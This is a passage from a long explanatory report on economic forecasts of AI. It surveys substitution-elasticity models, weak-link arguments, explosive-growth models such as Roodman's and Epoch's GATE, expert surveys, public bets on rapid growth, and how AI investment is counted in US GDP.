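| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 100 times as much remote work | Output with 1,000 times as much remote work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.5 | 1.9 times | 1.9 times |
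| 1 | 5.6 times | 12 times |
| 4 | 26 times | about 240 times |
| 10 | 31 times | about 300 times |

Barnett treats 0.5 as pessimistic and thinks a tenfold expansion is probable. Over a decade, a doubling would mean growth of about 7 per cent a year, and a tenfold rise would mean about 26 per cent. The function does not include chips, buildings or electricity, so it leaves out the cost of running the digital workers.

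The result also depends on how much of the economy's work can be done remotely. Using Dingel and Neiman's estimate of 46 per cent of pay, instead of 34 per cent, raises the limit at an elasticity of 0.5 from 1.9 times to about 2.6 times.

### The evidence from the pandemic

Barnett's main evidence for a high elasticity is the pandemic. About a third of American workers switched to working from home, yet GDP fell by only about 9 per cent between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and part of that fall came from people who stopped working. Barnett argues that output would have dropped much further if remote work were a poor substitute for in-person work. He estimated an elasticity of 12.9 by fitting his function to US data from 2008 onwards, but warns against taking the exact number seriously.

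The pandemic is weak evidence that doing far more of one task can make up for doing less of another, for example that a hundred times as much accounting could replace cleaning or surgery. An accountant who worked from home in April 2020 did much the same job for the same clients, so the switch showed only that accounting can move out of the office.

Barnett considers a similar explanation, that many jobs may always have been suitable for remote work and people went to the office for only a small gain in productivity. He says this would lead to the same conclusion, because a larger remote share leaves more work for AI to do. But the size of the gain would be very different. If 60 per cent of work were remote and the elasticity were 0.5, output would rise to about 4.4 times its starting level. Reaching ten times that level would take a remote share of 75 per cent.

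GDP is also an imperfect measure of how well remote work went. Barnett notes that it may have missed a decline in quality when doctors saw patients by video. Statisticians value state schools' output at cost, so the measured output of a school that kept paying its teachers could fall little even if its pupils learned much less online.

A published reply to Barnett adds that the tasks that moved online were probably the easiest to move, and that government stimulus supported GDP. Its more fundamental objection is that an elasticity that holds for a small change may not hold for a hundredfold one.

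To see why, suppose the economy consists of accounting and bricklaying. Remote work makes up three-quarters of the cost of accounting and a quarter of the cost of bricklaying, and neither industry can substitute one kind of work for the other. If accounting starts with 18 per cent of spending, remote work is 34 per cent of total costs, as in Barnett's data. Suppose too that customers readily accept accounting in place of bricklaying. When remote work becomes cheap, workers move from bricklaying to accounting and output rises quickly, so remote work looks like an excellent substitute for in-person work. But each unit of accounting still needs as much in-person work as before, which was a quarter of its original cost. Once every in-person worker is in accounting, output can't rise above 0.66 ÷ 0.25, or about 2.6 times its starting level.

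The reply's own version is slightly less rigid, with an elasticity that starts at about 10 and output that levels off at about 2.3 times its initial level. Other settings of the same model allow output to rise fiftyfold, so the reply does not establish that the gain would be small, but it does show that applying a pandemic estimate to an economy with billions of digital workers is unsafe.

Barnett also draws on research into how easily skilled workers can replace unskilled ones. A review of 682 estimates found that most were between 1 and 3, but journals tended to publish lower results, so the true value may be nearer 4. However, much skilled work, such as surgery, is not remote. For a pessimistic value, Barnett borrowed 0.5 from studies of how consumers choose between food and other goods. Those studies are weak evidence about production, and the true value may be lower still.

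### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume an elasticity of substitution between tasks of only 0.3. At that value every task is a "weak link", meaning that output would stay finite even if all the other tasks were in infinite supply.

Jones and Tonetti support their low value for the elasticity of substitution between tasks with research on capital and labour. Estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are almost always below 1, and one literature review puts the average at 0.3. In their model, the elasticity between tasks must be lower than the one between capital and labour, because firms can also respond to a change in prices by automating more tasks.

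Computers provide a more direct test. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing were a good substitute for other inputs, its share of income should have risen sharply. In American private business, that share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent. This is good evidence that bottlenecks in other inputs limited the gains from cheap computing. It is weaker evidence about AI, which may be able to remove some of those bottlenecks by doing work that earlier computers could not.

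Weak links delay the gains from automation. Suppose machines can do a fraction $\beta$ of all tasks without limit, and every displaced worker moves to the tasks that remain. Output then rises by a factor of:

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\beta}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

With an elasticity of 0.3, automating half of all tasks multiplies output by 2.7, automating 90 per cent multiplies it by 27, and automating 99 per cent multiplies it by about 720. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) therefore expects the large gains only after the vast majority of weak links have been removed.

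To estimate how fast that might happen, Jones and Tonetti first studied the past. American TFP in private business grew by 1.2 per cent a year between 1950 and 2023. They calculate that 87 per cent of that growth would have disappeared if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, even though existing machines would have kept improving. Automating a task brings little gain at first, because firms switch when a machine costs about the same as a worker. The gain comes later, because machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks they do. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research to estimate when tasks were automated, which they call a "heroic measurement".

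If AI continues the historical pattern, growth in their model reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as quickly as the computer industry did, incomes become infinite around 2060. Infinite income is not a realistic forecast, but the two results show how much growth depends on the speed of automation. One critic notes in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that growth in the fastest scenario reaches 13 per cent by 2040. The critic expects at least 30 per cent because they think automation will come sooner. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to weak links.

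### When no human bottleneck is left

The weak-link argument depends on there being some tasks that only people can do. If robots and software increase both remote and non-remote work tenfold in Barnett's function, output also rises tenfold, whether the elasticity is 0.3 or 10, because neither kind of work has become scarce relative to the other.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, analyzes this case. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the knowledge of how to turn computing power into every kind of useful work, including physical work done through machines. He separates bottleneck work, without which growth would eventually stall, from supplementary work, which may include the arts or hospitality. If computing power keeps growing, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary jobs, but these do not hold back growth.

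From then on, output depends on the total of computing power and human work, with human work counted as the computing power needed to replace it. Suppose the economy has 900 units of computing power and human work equivalent to another 100. Labour can earn at most 10 per cent of income. If computing power doubles, the total rises from 1,000 to 1,900, output grows by 90 per cent and labour's maximum share falls to about 5 per cent. In the long run, output grows as fast as computing power and the labour share approaches zero. This can happen without wages falling, and Restrepo finds that average wages would be higher than before AGI. He does not say when this would happen, and his result would not hold if a lack of energy or materials stopped computing power from growing.

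Cunningham, in *Taking AGI Literally*, gets a much faster result by treating AGI as additional labour. He supposes that the world starts with 100 million AGIs, each equivalent to one worker, and that their number doubles every year. If they all work in the United States, its effective workforce soon doubles every year as well. Cunningham says this would raise GDP by a third a year at first, but with his labour share of two-thirds the standard formula gives more:

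$$2^{2/3} \approx 1.59$$

GDP would therefore grow by 59 per cent even if capital stayed the same. As firms invested the extra income, annual GDP growth would approach 100 per cent.

Even slow adoption would not hold output back for long. Suppose potential output doubles every year, and the economy closes only 3.5 per cent of the gap between actual and potential output each year. After five years, potential output would be 32 times its starting level, and actual output would already have almost tripled.

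Cunningham replies to the bottleneck argument that an economy with tasks only humans can do does not yet have AGI. That is true by his definition, and growth in Jones and Tonetti's model also becomes explosive once the last weak links are gone. The dispute is therefore mostly about when AI and robots will be able to do the remaining tasks at a reasonable cost. Cunningham's figure of 100 million comes from the number of advanced chips likely to exist in 2030, and one chip may not do the work of one person. He accepts that land, energy and minerals would eventually limit growth.

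### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

Korinek and colleagues, writing in September 2026, modelled the years before AI can do everything. Jones is also one of the authors, and the model again treats tasks as complements, with an elasticity of 0.5. It covers the United States up to the start of 2030 and lets AI affect only cognitive work. Each scenario goes through the same steps:

1. AI takes over some work and helps people with the rest, which lowers costs.
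2. Firms need more machines and data centres for the work that AI has taken over. The return on capital rises, which attracts more investment.
3. Displaced workers look for jobs in other occupations, and some remain unemployed while they search.
4. New tasks for people replace some of those lost. One appears for every two automated tasks in the modest scenario and for every four in the substantial one, but none appears in the extreme one.
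5. A larger economy spends more on research, which adds a little to growth.

The results for 2030 are:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Fall in cost where firms use AI | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
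| Capital stock, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| **GDP, compared with no AI** | **+1.6%** | **+8.3%** | **+32.4%** |
| GDP growth over the previous year (2.0% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment rate (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Hulten's theorem approximates the full model's TFP gain well. In the extreme scenario it gives a gain of 14.4 per cent, compared with 13.4 per cent in the full model, according to the MIT Stone Center. But GDP rises by more than twice as much as TFP, because firms also add capital. In the growth accounting for the substantial scenario, additional capital adds about 5 percentage points to GDP and TFP adds about 3, while higher unemployment subtracts about half a point. Using a TFP estimate as a GDP forecast therefore understates growth.

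The supply of capital is also one of the model's least certain parts. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in what firms pay to use it. If it grew by only 1 per cent for each such rise, GDP in the extreme scenario would be 21 per cent higher than without AI, and average wages would be 9 per cent lower. If unlimited capital were available at the old rate of return, GDP would be 43 per cent higher and wages 30 per cent higher.

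The labour share matters less. Korinek and colleagues start from 60 per cent, but Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* reports that workers' share of American income fell to a record low of 53 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Using 53 per cent in Hulten's formula would lower the TFP gain in the substantial scenario from 3.2 to 2.9 per cent.

The scenarios are not forecasts and have no probabilities attached. A survey asked 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do and how widely people would use it. When the model uses the typical answers, GDP rises by 8.6 per cent, close to the substantial scenario, but agreement with the public is a weak test. The model leaves out robots and any recession caused by displaced workers spending less, and it gives AI little scope to speed up its own development. Its growth figures are probably too low because of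 the missing robots and the limited scope for faster AI development, while a recession would make them too high. GDP is nearly the same in all three scenarios until 2028, so current GDP cannot yet show which one is closest to reality.

### Estimates by assumption

The estimates below measure different things. Acemoglu estimates the effect on total factor productivity (TFP), as do Aghion and Bunel, and any additional capital would raise GDP further. Barnett's results describe the economy after AI has taken over remote work, however long that takes.

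| Estimate | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | AI changes 4.6% of tasks and saves 14.4% on them | TFP 0.66% higher after ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | AI changes 30% of tasks and saves about 23% on them | TFP 6.8% higher after ten years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | AI does 4% of work | GDP 1.6% higher in 2030 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | AI does 12% of work | GDP 8.3% higher in 2030 |
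| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | AI does 30% of work | GDP 32% higher in 2030 |
| Barnett for Epoch AI, pessimistic | AI does all remote work; elasticity 0.5 | GDP 1.9 times as large |
| Barnett for Epoch AI, optimistic | AI does all remote work; elasticity 10 | GDP more than 10 times as large |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pattern | Automation continues as in private business since 1950; elasticity 0.3 | Growth of 2.5% a year by 2075 |
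| Jones and Tonetti, break with the past | The whole economy automates like the computer industry; elasticity 0.3 | Growth accelerates without limit towards 2060 |
| Restrepo | AI can do all work and computing power keeps growing | Output eventually grows as fast as computing power |
| Cunningham | AGIs are equivalent to workers and double in number every year | GDP soon roughly doubles every year |

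## Forecasting from past growth and from growth models

Task-based estimates start from what AI can do. Forecasters can instead start from past economic growth, or from a growth model in which machines can replace workers. The results differ enormously, partly because past growth can be read in two ways. Income per head in the United States has grown at a nearly constant rate since the nineteenth century, which suggests that AI will not change growth much. But growth in world output appears to have accelerated over thousands of years, which suggests that it could accelerate again.

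### Steady growth or accelerating growth

American income per head has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, as Jones points out, doubling every 35 years. Americans adopted electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers during this period, but growth always returned to about 2 per cent. Someone who extrapolates from this record expects AI to become the latest source of growth without making it much faster. The data are good, but they can't show what happens when a technology replaces human thinking in general. Jones believes that growth could exceed 5 per cent a year if AI eventually automated nearly all the weak links.

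The other reading uses total world output, which also rises when population grows. The figures below are 2007 estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison, in 1990 dollars at purchasing power parity:

| Year | Population | Output per head | World output | Yearly growth since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 226 million | $467 | $105 billion | |
| 1000 | 267 million | $450 | $120 billion | 0.01% |
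| 1500 | 438 million | $566 | $248 billion | 0.15% |
| 1820 | 1,042 million | $666 | $694 billion | 0.32% |
| 2003 | 6,279 million | $6,516 | $40,913 billion | 2.25% |

Growth was faster in each period than in the one before. A forecast made in 1000, 1500 or 1820 by extrapolating past growth would have been far too low.

The economist Robin Hanson described this history in 2000 as a few sudden jumps between steady growth rates. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Growth therefore sped up about 280-fold with farming and a further 60-fold with industry. A third jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. But two jumps are very little evidence for predicting the size of a third, and even less for predicting its date.

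### Why accelerating growth reaches infinity

In Roodman (2020), *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, written for Open Philanthropy, the acceleration is continuous. The core of Roodman's model is one equation for world output $Y$:

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = s\,Y^{1+B} \qquad \text{so the growth rate is} \qquad g = s\,Y^{B}$$

Here $s$ is a constant and $B$ measures how strongly the growth rate responds to the size of the economy. If $B$ is zero, output grows exponentially at a constant rate, and if $B$ is positive, the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger. The full model also includes random shocks, so it gives a range of possible paths rather than one.

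Roodman's estimate of $B$, using data since 10,000 BCE, is about 0.55. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by 46 per cent, because $2^{0.55}$ is 1.46, and each doubling takes only 68 per cent as long as the last. If the first takes 20 years, the next ones take about 14, 9 and 6 years. The total time for all the doublings, however many there are, is:

$$20 + 13.7 + 9.3 + 6.4 + \dots = \frac{20}{1 - 0.683} \approx 63 \text{ years}$$

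An unlimited number of doublings therefore fits into 63 years. As Slate Star Codex's *1960* puts it, an economy that doubles every zero years might as well be infinite. Solving the equation gives the same result for any starting point:

$$Y^{-B} = Y_0^{-B} - B s t \qquad \text{which reaches zero at} \qquad t^* = \frac{1}{B\,g_0}$$

$Y_0$ is initial output and $g_0$ is the initial growth rate. When $Y^{-B}$ reaches zero, $Y$ is infinite. Output that grows exponentially never becomes infinite, however fast it grows.

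Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), puts the median date of the explosion at 2047 and calls the explosion "essentially inevitable" if the fitted model is right. Roodman doesn't take the model's prediction of infinite output literally. Including natural resources in the model avoids infinite output, though an explosion can then lead to a collapse. He concludes that the world economy tends towards instability rather than steady growth over the long term.

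For output to become infinite in 2047, the formula requires growth in 2020 to have been 1 ÷ (0.55 × 27), or 6.7 per cent, but the world economy normally grows by about 3 per cent a year. Starting from 3 per cent, the formula gives a date of about 2080. Roodman accepts that a model with more variables might better reproduce the stable growth of recent decades.

### How good the early figures are

Most of Maddison's early output figures are population estimates multiplied by an assumed income. He assumed that people needed at least $400 a year to survive, and he set income at or slightly above that level for much of the ancient world. In his figures, population growth accounts for about three-quarters of the rise in output between the years 1 and 1500. The population estimates are also uncertain, because few states took censuses and fewer records have survived.

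The economist Brad De Long produced a series reaching back a million years. For the distant past, he inferred income from the speed of population growth, assuming that better-fed populations grow faster. His preferred version also adjusts for new kinds of goods, following Nordhaus. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses the version without that adjustment and finds that growth rates rise roughly in proportion to the size of the economy, which corresponds to a $B$ of about 1. But where the series infers income from population growth, it cannot provide independent evidence of how the two are related.

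In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel refitted the curves and concluded that the data do not support a growth rate proportional to the economy's size. He argued that a few separate changes in the growth rate, as in Hanson's account, could also explain the record. A reply in the comments points out that output reaches infinity in finite time for any $B$ above zero, not only for $B = 1$.

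That is true, but the date depends heavily on the value of $B$. Starting from growth of 3 per cent, output becomes infinite after 33 years if $B$ is 1, after 61 years if it is 0.55 and after 333 years if it is 0.1. A forecaster cannot tell from data this poor whether to expect an explosion this century or several centuries from now. Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, calls the past a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth, and says he is far from confident.

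Growth clearly accelerated at some point. World output per head is now about $26,000 a year at purchasing power parity. If it had grown by 2 per cent a year for the past 500 years, people in the 1520s would have lived on about $1.30 a year, which is impossible. Income per head must therefore have grown much more slowly for most of history. The data do not show whether the acceleration was gradual or when it stopped.

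### Why growth stopped accelerating

According to Maddison, world output grew by almost 5 per cent a year between 1950 and 1973, and growth has been slower since. Tom Davidson offered an explanation that fits both readings in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. For most of history, more output meant that more people survived, and more people had more ideas, which raised output again. In the late nineteenth century, families in richer countries began to have fewer children, so extra output no longer produced extra people.

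In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson adds that new ideas probably get harder to find. If they do, a steady rise in income requires a growing number of people looking for them. On this view, 2 per cent growth could slow if the population stops growing, or speed up if something other than people could do the research.

AI could restore the feedback if machines could do everything that workers do. Suppose such a machine costs $100,000 and produces $40,000 of output a year after running costs and wear. If its owners spend half of that on new machines, each machine pays for a fifth of another every year, so the number of machines and the economy's output both grow by 20 per cent a year. If the machine cost $1 million, growth would be only 2 per cent.

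Human workers break this loop because firms cannot manufacture them. A firm that keeps buying equipment for the same number of workers gains less from each purchase than from the one before.

The 20 per cent growth rate in this example is fast but constant. Growth accelerates if the machines also do research that makes machines cheaper. If the cost of a machine falls by a fifth each time the number of machines doubles, the growth rate rises by a quarter with each doubling, as in Roodman's equation with a $B$ of about 0.32.

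Limited resources hold back growth. If land and minerals account for a tenth of costs and their supply is fixed, doubling the number of machines raises output by only 87 per cent. Growth then accelerates only if research more than makes up the difference. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* cites the historian Ian Morris, who says there are not enough resources of the kind now in use to sustain even 3.5 per cent annual growth for a century, which would make the economy about 30 times as large. Growth of 30 per cent a year, the usual threshold for "explosive" growth, would reach that size in 13 years.

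### Epoch AI's GATE model

Epoch AI built a larger model of this feedback, which *GATE* (2025) describes. It has three parts:

1. Investment in chips, data centres and research increases "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms.
2. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the tasks that people do, and provides more digital workers for each task.
3. Automation raises output, and part of the extra output goes back into AI.

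With the default settings, world output grows by 30 per cent a year by 2035. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth can pass 20 per cent once AI has automated 30 per cent of tasks, but that growth above 30 per cent requires automating 50 to 70 per cent of them.

The weak-link formula from the previous section helps explain why partial automation has such a large effect. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, unlimited machine work on 30 per cent of tasks roughly doubles output, provided displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. Growth averages almost 20 per cent a year if that happens in four years, compared with 7 per cent if it takes ten. It falls back afterwards unless AI takes over more tasks. GATE's high growth rates therefore depend at least as much on the speed of automation as on its extent.

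They also depend on how much the tasks that are not automated limit the gains from automating the others. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, quotes another GATE result of 12 per cent growth with 40 per cent of tasks automated. This result must come from less favourable settings, since the default gives more growth with less automation. Even 12 per cent would match the fastest growth in East Asian economies in the twentieth century, when they could copy technology from richer countries.

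GATE's investment figures are harder to believe. The model assumes that a single decision-maker, which economists call a social planner, directs the whole economy's investment to maximize people's consumption over time. In the default version, the planner also knows how AI will develop. Cunningham reports that the model's optimal AI investment for 2025 was about $25 trillion, roughly a fifth of world output. No real investors would commit that much on a forecast. An optional setting makes the planner uncertain about AI, which should slow investment and automation.

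Other simplifications affect the results in both directions. The model leaves out new tasks for people and does not distinguish between manual and cognitive tasks in how hard they are to automate. It ignores shortages of training data, which could slow growth, but also technical progress unrelated to AI, which would add to it. Ege Erdil, who led the work, said he did not personally expect growth of 30 per cent a year in the United States over the next ten years. GATE is more useful for showing which assumptions produce explosive growth than for predicting when it will happen.

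### What economists and AI experts expect

Surveys show how specialists combine this evidence. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a collaboration between the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked specialists and members of the public about the US economy in 2030 and 2050. According to a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, the survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 experts on AI or AI policy, 38 forecasters with unusually accurate records, and 401 ordinary Americans.

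The respondents considered three scenarios for what AI would be able to do by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can shorten years of research to months or days, and it surpasses every freelance programmer, paralegal and customer service agent. A capability counts only if AI can do the task as cheaply and reliably as people, but the scenario doesn't specify how widely firms have adopted it.

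Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 per cent chance and the "moderate" one a 47 per cent chance. AI experts put the two together at 62 per cent, almost the same as the economists' 61 per cent. The growth forecasts were much less dramatic than the scenarios:

| Forecast for US GDP | Growth a year |
|---|---|
| Typical government and private forecasts, long run | 1.7% |
| Typical government and private forecasts, medium run | 2.0% |
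| Median of every group in the survey, all scenarios considered | 2.5% |
| Economists, 2050, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% |
| Experts as a whole, if AI progress is rapid | about 4% |

Annual growth of 3.5 per cent instead of 2.5 per cent would make the economy 25 per cent larger in 2050. Economists' 80 per cent range for growth in 2050 under the rapid scenario was wide, from 1 to 7 per cent. They attributed their caution to slow adoption, an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Several noted that no developed economy had ever sustained double-digit growth. Some of the most optimistic respondents doubted that US GDP would still be a useful measure and asked whether it would include production in space.

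Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI would improve. For example, an economist might expect growth of 3.5 per cent if AI progress is rapid and 2.4 per cent otherwise. Raising the chance of rapid progress from 14 to 50 per cent would lift the overall forecast only from 2.55 to 2.95 per cent. A second economist who kept the chance at 14 per cent but expected 15 per cent growth under rapid progress would forecast about 4.2 per cent overall.

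This contradicts Cunningham's view that the dispute is mostly about AI's abilities. But AI in the rapid scenario cannot do all work, so some human bottlenecks could remain. Economists who expect 3.5 per cent growth in that scenario might expect far more if AI removed those bottlenecks. The survey also closed in February 2026, and respondents might now think rapid progress is more likely. If the example is typical, that alone would not change their growth forecasts much.

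More discussion has not narrowed the disagreement either. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which 89 highly accurate forecasters and 80 AI experts estimated the chance that world output would grow by more than 15 per cent in a single year before 2100. The forecasters' median estimate was 5 per cent and the AI experts' was 25 per cent. After the groups exchanged arguments, the forecasters' median fell to 2.5 per cent and the experts' stayed the same. In a follow-up, 22 people each spent 20 to 80 hours studying the opposing case, but their forecasts did not converge. The article argues that people reasonably stay close to their initial beliefs because the arguments on both sides are weak evidence.

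### The case against double-digit growth

Many people in the AI industry expect much faster growth than the survey's respondents do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that AI could raise growth to 10 to 15 per cent a year. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that growth could reach 30 per cent or more. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic advised people to plan for an economy that doubles in the 2030s, possibly more than once.

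Moll and Imas (2026) argue in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that growth above 10 per cent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 per cent a more reasonable baseline, even though they say the predicted explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening.

Moll and Imas recommend deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years and only then working out the growth rate. Doubling in 15 years requires growth of 4.7 per cent a year, because $2^{1/15}$ is 1.047. The same calculation for other rates gives:

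| Growth a year | Economy after 15 years | Economy after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.35 times as large | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 51 times | 2,600 times |

If growth is slow at first, it must be faster later to achieve a doubling by the same date. If growth stays at 2 per cent a year for five years, doubling by year 15 requires 6.1 per cent a year for the remaining ten.

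The conversion is a good way to check whether a forecaster expects what a growth rate implies. It does not show that the rate is impossible, since a hundredfold rise might also have sounded absurd to someone in 1820. It also applies only to growth that lasts, because a single year of 15 per cent growth would leave the economy just 15 per cent larger.

The main argument of Moll and Imas is that double-digit growth needs five things to go right:

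- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, rather than on scarce goods or on services they want from other people.
- Customers can afford the extra output and firms invest to produce it.
- AI does not cause cyber incidents that destroy a lot of economic value.
- AI automates research and so makes technology improve explosively.

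Moll and Imas accept that a standard textbook model can produce explosive growth once capital replaces labour, but they object that such models take five conditions for granted. If each condition had a 60 per cent chance of holding and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be only 8 per cent. The joint chance should be higher than that because the conditions are not independent. For example, AI that automated research would probably also speed up automation elsewhere.

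A short burst of growth does not require every condition. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, US growth reaches 15.4 per cent in the year to 2030, although AI has little scope to speed up research. Faster research is more plausibly necessary for growth that stays in double digits for a decade or longer, because the gains from automating a fixed set of tasks eventually run out.

### The spread of published forecasts

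Cunningham collected 14 published forecasts of how much AI will add to growth. They include work by Goldman Sachs, by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, which analyses US economic policy, and by the academic economists Korinek and Suh. The table shows some of them alongside the forecasts already discussed:

| Forecast | What it measures | Rate a year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Addition to US TFP growth | 0.07 points |
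| Penn Wharton Budget Model | Addition to US productivity and GDP growth | 0.15 points |
| IMF | Addition to European productivity growth | 0.2 points |
| OECD (2024) | Addition to US TFP growth | 0.25–0.6 points |
| Goldman Sachs | Addition to US labour productivity growth | 1.5 points |
| Moll and Imas | US GDP growth, as a rough baseline | 4–5% |
| Amodei | GDP growth | 10–15% |
| Korinek and Suh | GDP growth if AI can do all work within 20 years | 18% |
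| GATE, default settings | World output growth by 2035 | 30% |

The estimates differ partly because they address different questions. Cunningham lists the figures from GATE and from Korinek and Suh as additions to growth, but these are total growth rates. Korinek and Suh assume that AI will be able to do all work, whereas Acemoglu estimates the effect of AI on less than 5 per cent of tasks.

The agreement among the low forecasts is also weaker evidence than it looks. The IMF's estimate uses Acemoglu's method and most of his inputs, and Penn Wharton's uses the same 23 per cent figure for the tasks that firms can profitably automate. The Bank for International Settlements assumes that AI adds 1.5 points to productivity growth, partly because Goldman Sachs had found the same figure. If the shared inputs are out of date, several forecasts are wrong for the same reason.

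AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the gap between the highest and lowest forecasts at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035. That must be a total over several years, because even at 30 per cent growth, US GDP would rise from $32.6 trillion in 2026 to only about $350 trillion in 2035. The calculation also applies GATE's world growth rate to the United States.

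### What each side would accept as evidence

Some people on each side have agreed on a test. In August 2026, Moll and the investor Andrew Ho bet against the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per head is at least 15 per cent above its previous peak, which must be at least a year earlier. Moll's side staked $240,000 and MacAskill's side $60,000, so the bet favours MacAskill's side only if the chance of such growth is more than 20 per cent.

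The terms deal with several of the problems in GDP data:

- Using the previous peak excludes recoveries from recessions. In the second quarter of 2021, US GDP was about 12 per cent higher than a year earlier, mainly because the economy had shrunk so much in the pandemic.
- Only human beings count in the population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems.
- If the first estimate falls between 14.5 and 15.5 per cent, both sides wait for BEA's third estimate. Later revisions do not reopen the bet.

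They do not exclude an accounting change like Ireland's in 2015, which raised GDP by 26 per cent in a year. Moving patents is very unlikely to have the same effect on an economy as large as that of the US, but a major change in BEA's methods might. The two sides agreed to appoint a neutral arbiter for disputes.

Smith's *Roundup #88* (2026) reports that the stakes had grown to $425,000 by September. Smith notes that the fast-growth side is betting on far faster growth than the survey forecast, since even the AI experts' most optimistic forecast was 5.3 per cent. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that Hanson has since backed Moll's side. This is consistent with Hanson's account of history, because he can expect another jump eventually without expecting it by 2033.

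An older bet between Barnett and Ted Sanders runs until 2043. Barnett wins if either world output or world energy use rises more than 30 per cent above its previous yearly peak, according to Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*. The energy test could detect a huge expansion of production that statisticians had not valued properly, but it would miss growth that came mainly from using energy more efficiently. The stakes are shares in a stock market fund rather than fixed sums, so the winner would share in any boom.

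Evidence could also arrive before either bet ends. AI Frontiers suggests watching whether AI spreads in heavily regulated industries such as health care, and whether research output starts to rise with spending on computing rather than with the number of researchers. Steady growth of 4 or 5 per cent would be harder to interpret. Moll would win his bet, but the United States would be growing at about twice its usual rate, and forecasters could no longer safely rely on the 150-year trend.

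## Finding AI in current GDP and productivity figures

US real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 per cent in the second, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). BEA's first estimate for the third quarter was 3.4 per cent. Growth sped up mainly because of investment and government spending. The accounts have no line for AI, so economists have to estimate how much of the investment was for AI from categories that also cover ordinary computers, software and buildings.

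### Where an AI dollar lands

The effect of AI spending on GDP depends on who buys what. The table builds on examples from *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) by Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, three economists at the Bank of Italy.

| What somebody buys | Where it goes in the accounts | Direct effect on US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers for a data centre | Investment in computers, minus imports | Only the American part of the price |
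| A data-centre building | Investment in structures | Most of the price |
| Computing power to train a new model | Investment in research and development | The full price, if the data centre is American |
| Software that a firm will use for years | Investment in software | The full price, if the software is American |
| AI or cloud services for a firm's daily work | Inputs that the firm uses up | None, unless the firm produces more |
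| A household's chatbot subscription | Consumption | The full price, if the service is American |
| A foreign firm's use of an American data centre | Exports of computer services | The full price |

Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a modern rack of 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million, including its share of the building, power supply and cooling. The server rack accounts for about $3 million of that. If the owner imports the rack, investment rises by $4.5 million, imports by $3 million and GDP by $1.5 million.

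Once the rack is running, it can add more to GDP every year than its construction did. Cloud companies charge $6.6–10.1 million a year to rent out an equivalent rack, which costs about $0.2 million a year to run. If an AI company rents it to serve household subscribers or to train a new model, nearly all of the rent shows up in GDP. If a carmaker rents it to run a production line, GDP rises only if the carmaker produces more.

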